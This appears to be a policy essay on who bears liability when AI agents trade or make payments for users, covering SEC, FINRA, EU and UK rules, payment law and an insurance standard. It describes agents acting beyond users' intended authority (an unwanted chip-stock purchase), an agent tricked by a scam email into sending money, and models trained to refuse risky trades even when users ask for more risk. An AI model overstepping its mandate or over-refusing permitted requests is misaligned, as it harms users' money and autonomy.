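LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, says it is unsettled whether an AI agent that manages a user's money gives investment advice. If it does, the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it, or the firm that licenses it to users could count as the investment adviser under the law. The lawyers think the SEC may decide this case by case through enforcement, and that the resulting lawsuits could last for years.

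*Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, notes that a registered firm's obligations don't change when generative AI produces its recommendations. A registered robo-adviser whose model bought the chip stock would therefore have to answer for a breach of its fiduciary duty. An unregistered company whose agent made the same trade might owe the user only what its contract promised.

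*The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some software developers use licence agreements to disclaim liability. It also says it is unclear how liability is divided between a model's developer and a company that builds a product on the model.

### What American regulators have said

*GenAI*, part of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, warns that agents may act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". Actual authority can be broader than intended authority. A user who gives an agent unrestricted access and types "grow it faster" may have authorised it to buy the chip stock without intending it to. A written mandate brings the agent's actual authority closer to what the user intended.

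FINRA suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions, where to require human oversight, and how to restrict what agents can do. It also reminds them that its ordinary supervision rule applies. But the guidance is for firms that build or use agents, and doesn't address brokers whose customers bring their own agents. Ruppert's follow-up, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, lists trade execution among the uses firms are exploring and states that it creates no new requirements.

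The SEC's main statements came before the first Robinhood launch. On 3 February 2026 Brian Daly, who directs the SEC division that oversees investment advisers and funds, said worries about liability were slowing AI adoption but "should not be insurmountable". According to Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026), Daly invited firms to propose pilot programmes and request no-action letters, in which SEC staff say they won't recommend enforcement against a described practice.

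In May, SEC chairman Atkins (2026) said in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy", and that the SEC would not dictate which models firms use. The principle is clear enough for a broker's own agent, but much less clear when the broker supplies the account, another company supplies the agent, and the customer connects the two, because each could say that someone else deployed the agent.

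On 23 June seven House Democrats put this problem to Atkins in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026). They quoted disclaimers that match Robinhood's without naming the company, and asked 13 questions, including:

- whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes a broker's duties, such as those under Regulation Best Interest
- when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or adviser
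- whether agents will have to act in the user's best interest
- whether the SEC has required or recommended guardrails such as limits on funding, positions and order size
- whether the SEC has enough legal authority, or Congress needs to act

The letter asked for answers by 31 July. The SEC had published none by 13 August, according to *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026), a post on a personal blog. One blogger's search is weak evidence, and the SEC may have replied privately or after that date. According to the same post, Atkins's 7 July statement on the SEC's regulatory agenda announced no rule on agentic trading. The signatories belong to the minority party until January 2027, and the SEC doesn't have to answer them publicly.

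The letter also urged the SEC to return to a proposal it made in July 2023 on "predictive data analytics", meaning technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. The proposal would have required brokers and advisers to look for conflicts of interest in such technology, then eliminate or neutralise any that put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's. Disclosing them would not have been enough. Critics objected that the definition was broad enough to include ordinary spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others.

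The proposal would have helped the user with the chip stock only if the broker or adviser had gained from steering the user towards it. It is more relevant to a firm that designs its agent to trade often because the firm earns money on each trade, or to keep too much of users' money in the firm's own cash account, as Schwab's robo-adviser did.

### The European Union and Britain

European regulators also rely mainly on existing rules. ESMA said in May 2024 that a firm's management is responsible for its decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. An EU firm that uses an agent to manage a portfolio must therefore meet the usual suitability requirements. But MiFID II lets brokers carry out customers' own orders for ordinary listed shares without assessing whether the shares are suitable for the customer. A broker that only receives orders from a customer's agent could rely on that exemption,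 which leaves much the same gap as in the United States.

The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, but not investment advice or trading. New product liability rules cover defective software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, people can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not for a purely financial loss such as the $3,120. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

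Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI. Its Consumer Duty already requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, even when they give no advice. The user could argue that a broker should have foreseen that an agent would misread instructions, and could take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order regulated firms to pay compensation. Neither the duty nor the ombudsman covers an agent provider that the FCA doesn't regulate.

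### When an authorised agent makes an unauthorised payment

American payment law doesn't cover the chip stock trade, because it excludes transfers made mainly to buy or sell regulated securities. Suppose instead that the agent is allowed to pay bills from the user's bank account and sends $3,000 to a stranger.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers, and the Truth in Lending Act does the same for credit cards. As Quick and colleagues explain, these protections generally exclude transactions by someone the consumer has authorised to use the account or card. The consumer must bear the loss at first and then try to recover the money from that person.

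Under the official commentary on the rules for bank transfers, a consumer who gives someone access to an account is fully liable if that person transfers more than they were allowed to, until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. By analogy, the user would bear the $3,000 loss. A court could reject the analogy because an agent is not legally a person, but it might then treat the payment as the user's own.

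If an agent starts making wrong payments, the user should therefore notify the bank at once as well as disconnect the agent. The user has a better claim if a criminal steals the login and makes the payment. A payment is harder to classify when a scam email tricks the agent into making it, because the authorised agent still sends the money.

Credit card customers can also dispute charges for goods that never arrive. That protects the user if an agent buys from a dishonest shop, but not if it buys the wrong laptop and the shop delivers it. It's uncertain whether even the basic protection applies to cryptocurrency, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act doesn't define the "funds" it covers and few courts have considered the question.

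Some of the people Quick and colleagues consulted want to treat a mistake by a customer's AI agent like a mistake by a human agent, so that the customer and the agent provider would share the loss. Merchants have a reason to support this because they usually bear the cost of disputed online card payments, which also gives them an incentive to block agents altogether.

In the EU and Britain, a payment counts as authorised only if the customer consented to it. The bank must promptly refund unauthorised payments, and the customer usually bears at most €50 of the loss in the EU or £35 in Britain, unless the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent. Banks usually have to tie a customer's approval of an online payment to its amount and payee. A user who approved a $1,500 payment to the landlord would have a good claim if the agent changed the payee, but if the user had given the agent broad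 consent to make payments, the bank could argue that the payment was authorised.

### The Agentic Risk Standard

An insurance contract could settle in advance who pays. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of open-source rules for holding money and paying compensation when an agent does a job. Some of the researchers work for companies that build payment and trading systems for agents, including T54. Chandler Fang, T54's founder, says in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that the financial system currently has to pass all liability back to a human.

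For a simple task, such as writing a report, the user risks only the fee. A third party holds the fee in escrow and pays the agent provider once an evaluator confirms that the work meets the agreement. Otherwise the user gets the fee back.

Escrow of the fee isn't enough when an agent needs the user's capital before anyone can check the result. The standard then adds optional insurance:

1. An underwriter estimates the risk and quotes a premium. It may also require the agent provider to lock up collateral.
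2. The user pays the premium and the provider posts the collateral. If either refuses, the job stops unless the user explicitly accepts the full risk.
3. The money is released, and the agent does the job and submits evidence such as a bank receipt.
4. If an evaluator finds a failure that the policy covers, the underwriter compensates the user up to the agreed limit, and the provider can lose its collateral.

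In the paper's example, a user exchanges $10 for Canadian dollars. The fee is $2, the premium is $0.20 and the collateral is $1.

The standard leaves it to the parties to define which failures the policy covers. It could cover an order that broke the mandate, such as the one for the chip stock. It probably shouldn't cover a fall in an index fund that the user had authorised, because insuring that would mean guaranteeing the market. The evaluator can also use the mandate to measure the loss, excluding the $780 that would have been lost anyway.

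Hua and colleagues suggest a simple formula for the premium:

premium = p × (1 − c) × M × (1 + λ)

Here p is the probability of a covered failure, c is the share of the money that collateral covers, M is the amount at risk, and λ is the underwriter's margin for costs and profit. The formula assumes that a failure loses everything. A year's cover on the $7,800, with no collateral and a 30% margin, costs about $101 if p is 1% and $10 if p is 0.1%. The higher premium would use up about half of the roughly $195 a year that the average user gains from holding equities.

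Testing could therefore pay for itself, since 3,000 clean test runs instead of 300 would justify the cheaper policy.

Collateral lowers the premium but ties up the provider's money. If the provider covers half of the $7,800 and its capital costs 8% a year, locking up $3,900 costs $312 a year, and the provider would probably pass that cost on to the user. Locking up the same amount for one day, while someone checks that an order matched the mandate, costs less than a dollar. The standard therefore suits individual orders much better than years of investment performance.

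Hua and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation of 5,000 jobs with invented figures. With no margin added to the premium, users bought cover for 45% of jobs, and average losses were 61% lower than without insurance. When the margin doubled the premium, users bought cover for only 13% of jobs, and losses were 24% lower.

In the run with no margin, the underwriter charged exactly its expected losses and lost $1,412 through bad luck. A real insurer needs a margin to survive such luck. Misjudging the risk was far more dangerous. An underwriter that failed to recognise any risk set its prices so low that it sold cover on 82% of jobs, and it lost $67,483. The average job in the simulation had a 15% chance of failure, which is far too high for jobs that handle savings, so the results don't predict what real cover would cost or how many people would buy it.

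### How liability changes the default

When the user bears every loss, as under Robinhood's terms, a firm saves little by preventing errors, though it still has to worry about its reputation. If it also earns money on each trade, it has a reason to offer agents that trade often. It has no financial reason to choose the 33% equity share over a riskier one.

If the firm had to pay for every loss, it would take too little risk. On the earlier assumptions, the default portfolio loses money in about one year in six, and reimbursing those losses would cost an average of about $130 a year. A firm that charges 0.25% on the $23,500 earns $59 a year, so it would keep the user in cash to avoid paying for losses.

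A vaguer duty to avoid "too much" risk has the same effect, but milder. If 200,000 users with $23,500 each held cash instead of the default, they would be worse off by the equivalent of about $39 million a year. Few would complain, because none would see a loss on a statement.

Making the model's developer liable could spread that caution to every product that uses the model. The developer usually can't see the user's mandate or other savings, so the easiest way to avoid claims is to train the model to refuse risky trades. Experiments by Ouyang and colleagues suggest that such a model might remain too cautious even when the user asks for more risk. The developer is better placed to pay for defects in the model itself, such as regularly misreading a common phrase.

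A better rule would make the agent provider liable for departures from the mandate, whether the agent took too much risk or too little. The provider would owe the user $3,120 for the chip stock. If it wrongly left the $7,800 in savings for a year while the index fund gained 20%, it would owe about $1,250. The broker would pay if it had agreed to block orders outside the mandate and let one through. The user would bear losses from the default and from any departure they had authorised. The provider would then gain nothing by holding too much cash, as long as the default itself includes equities.

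The provider chooses the agent's default, and might choose cash to avoid complaints. A rule like the American one for pension defaults could protect providers that use an approved default, while leaving them liable for their agents' errors.

The mandate would need to be on record before each trade. Otherwise a user could type "grow it faster", keep the gains if the chip stock rose, and claim the agent had misunderstood if the stock fell.
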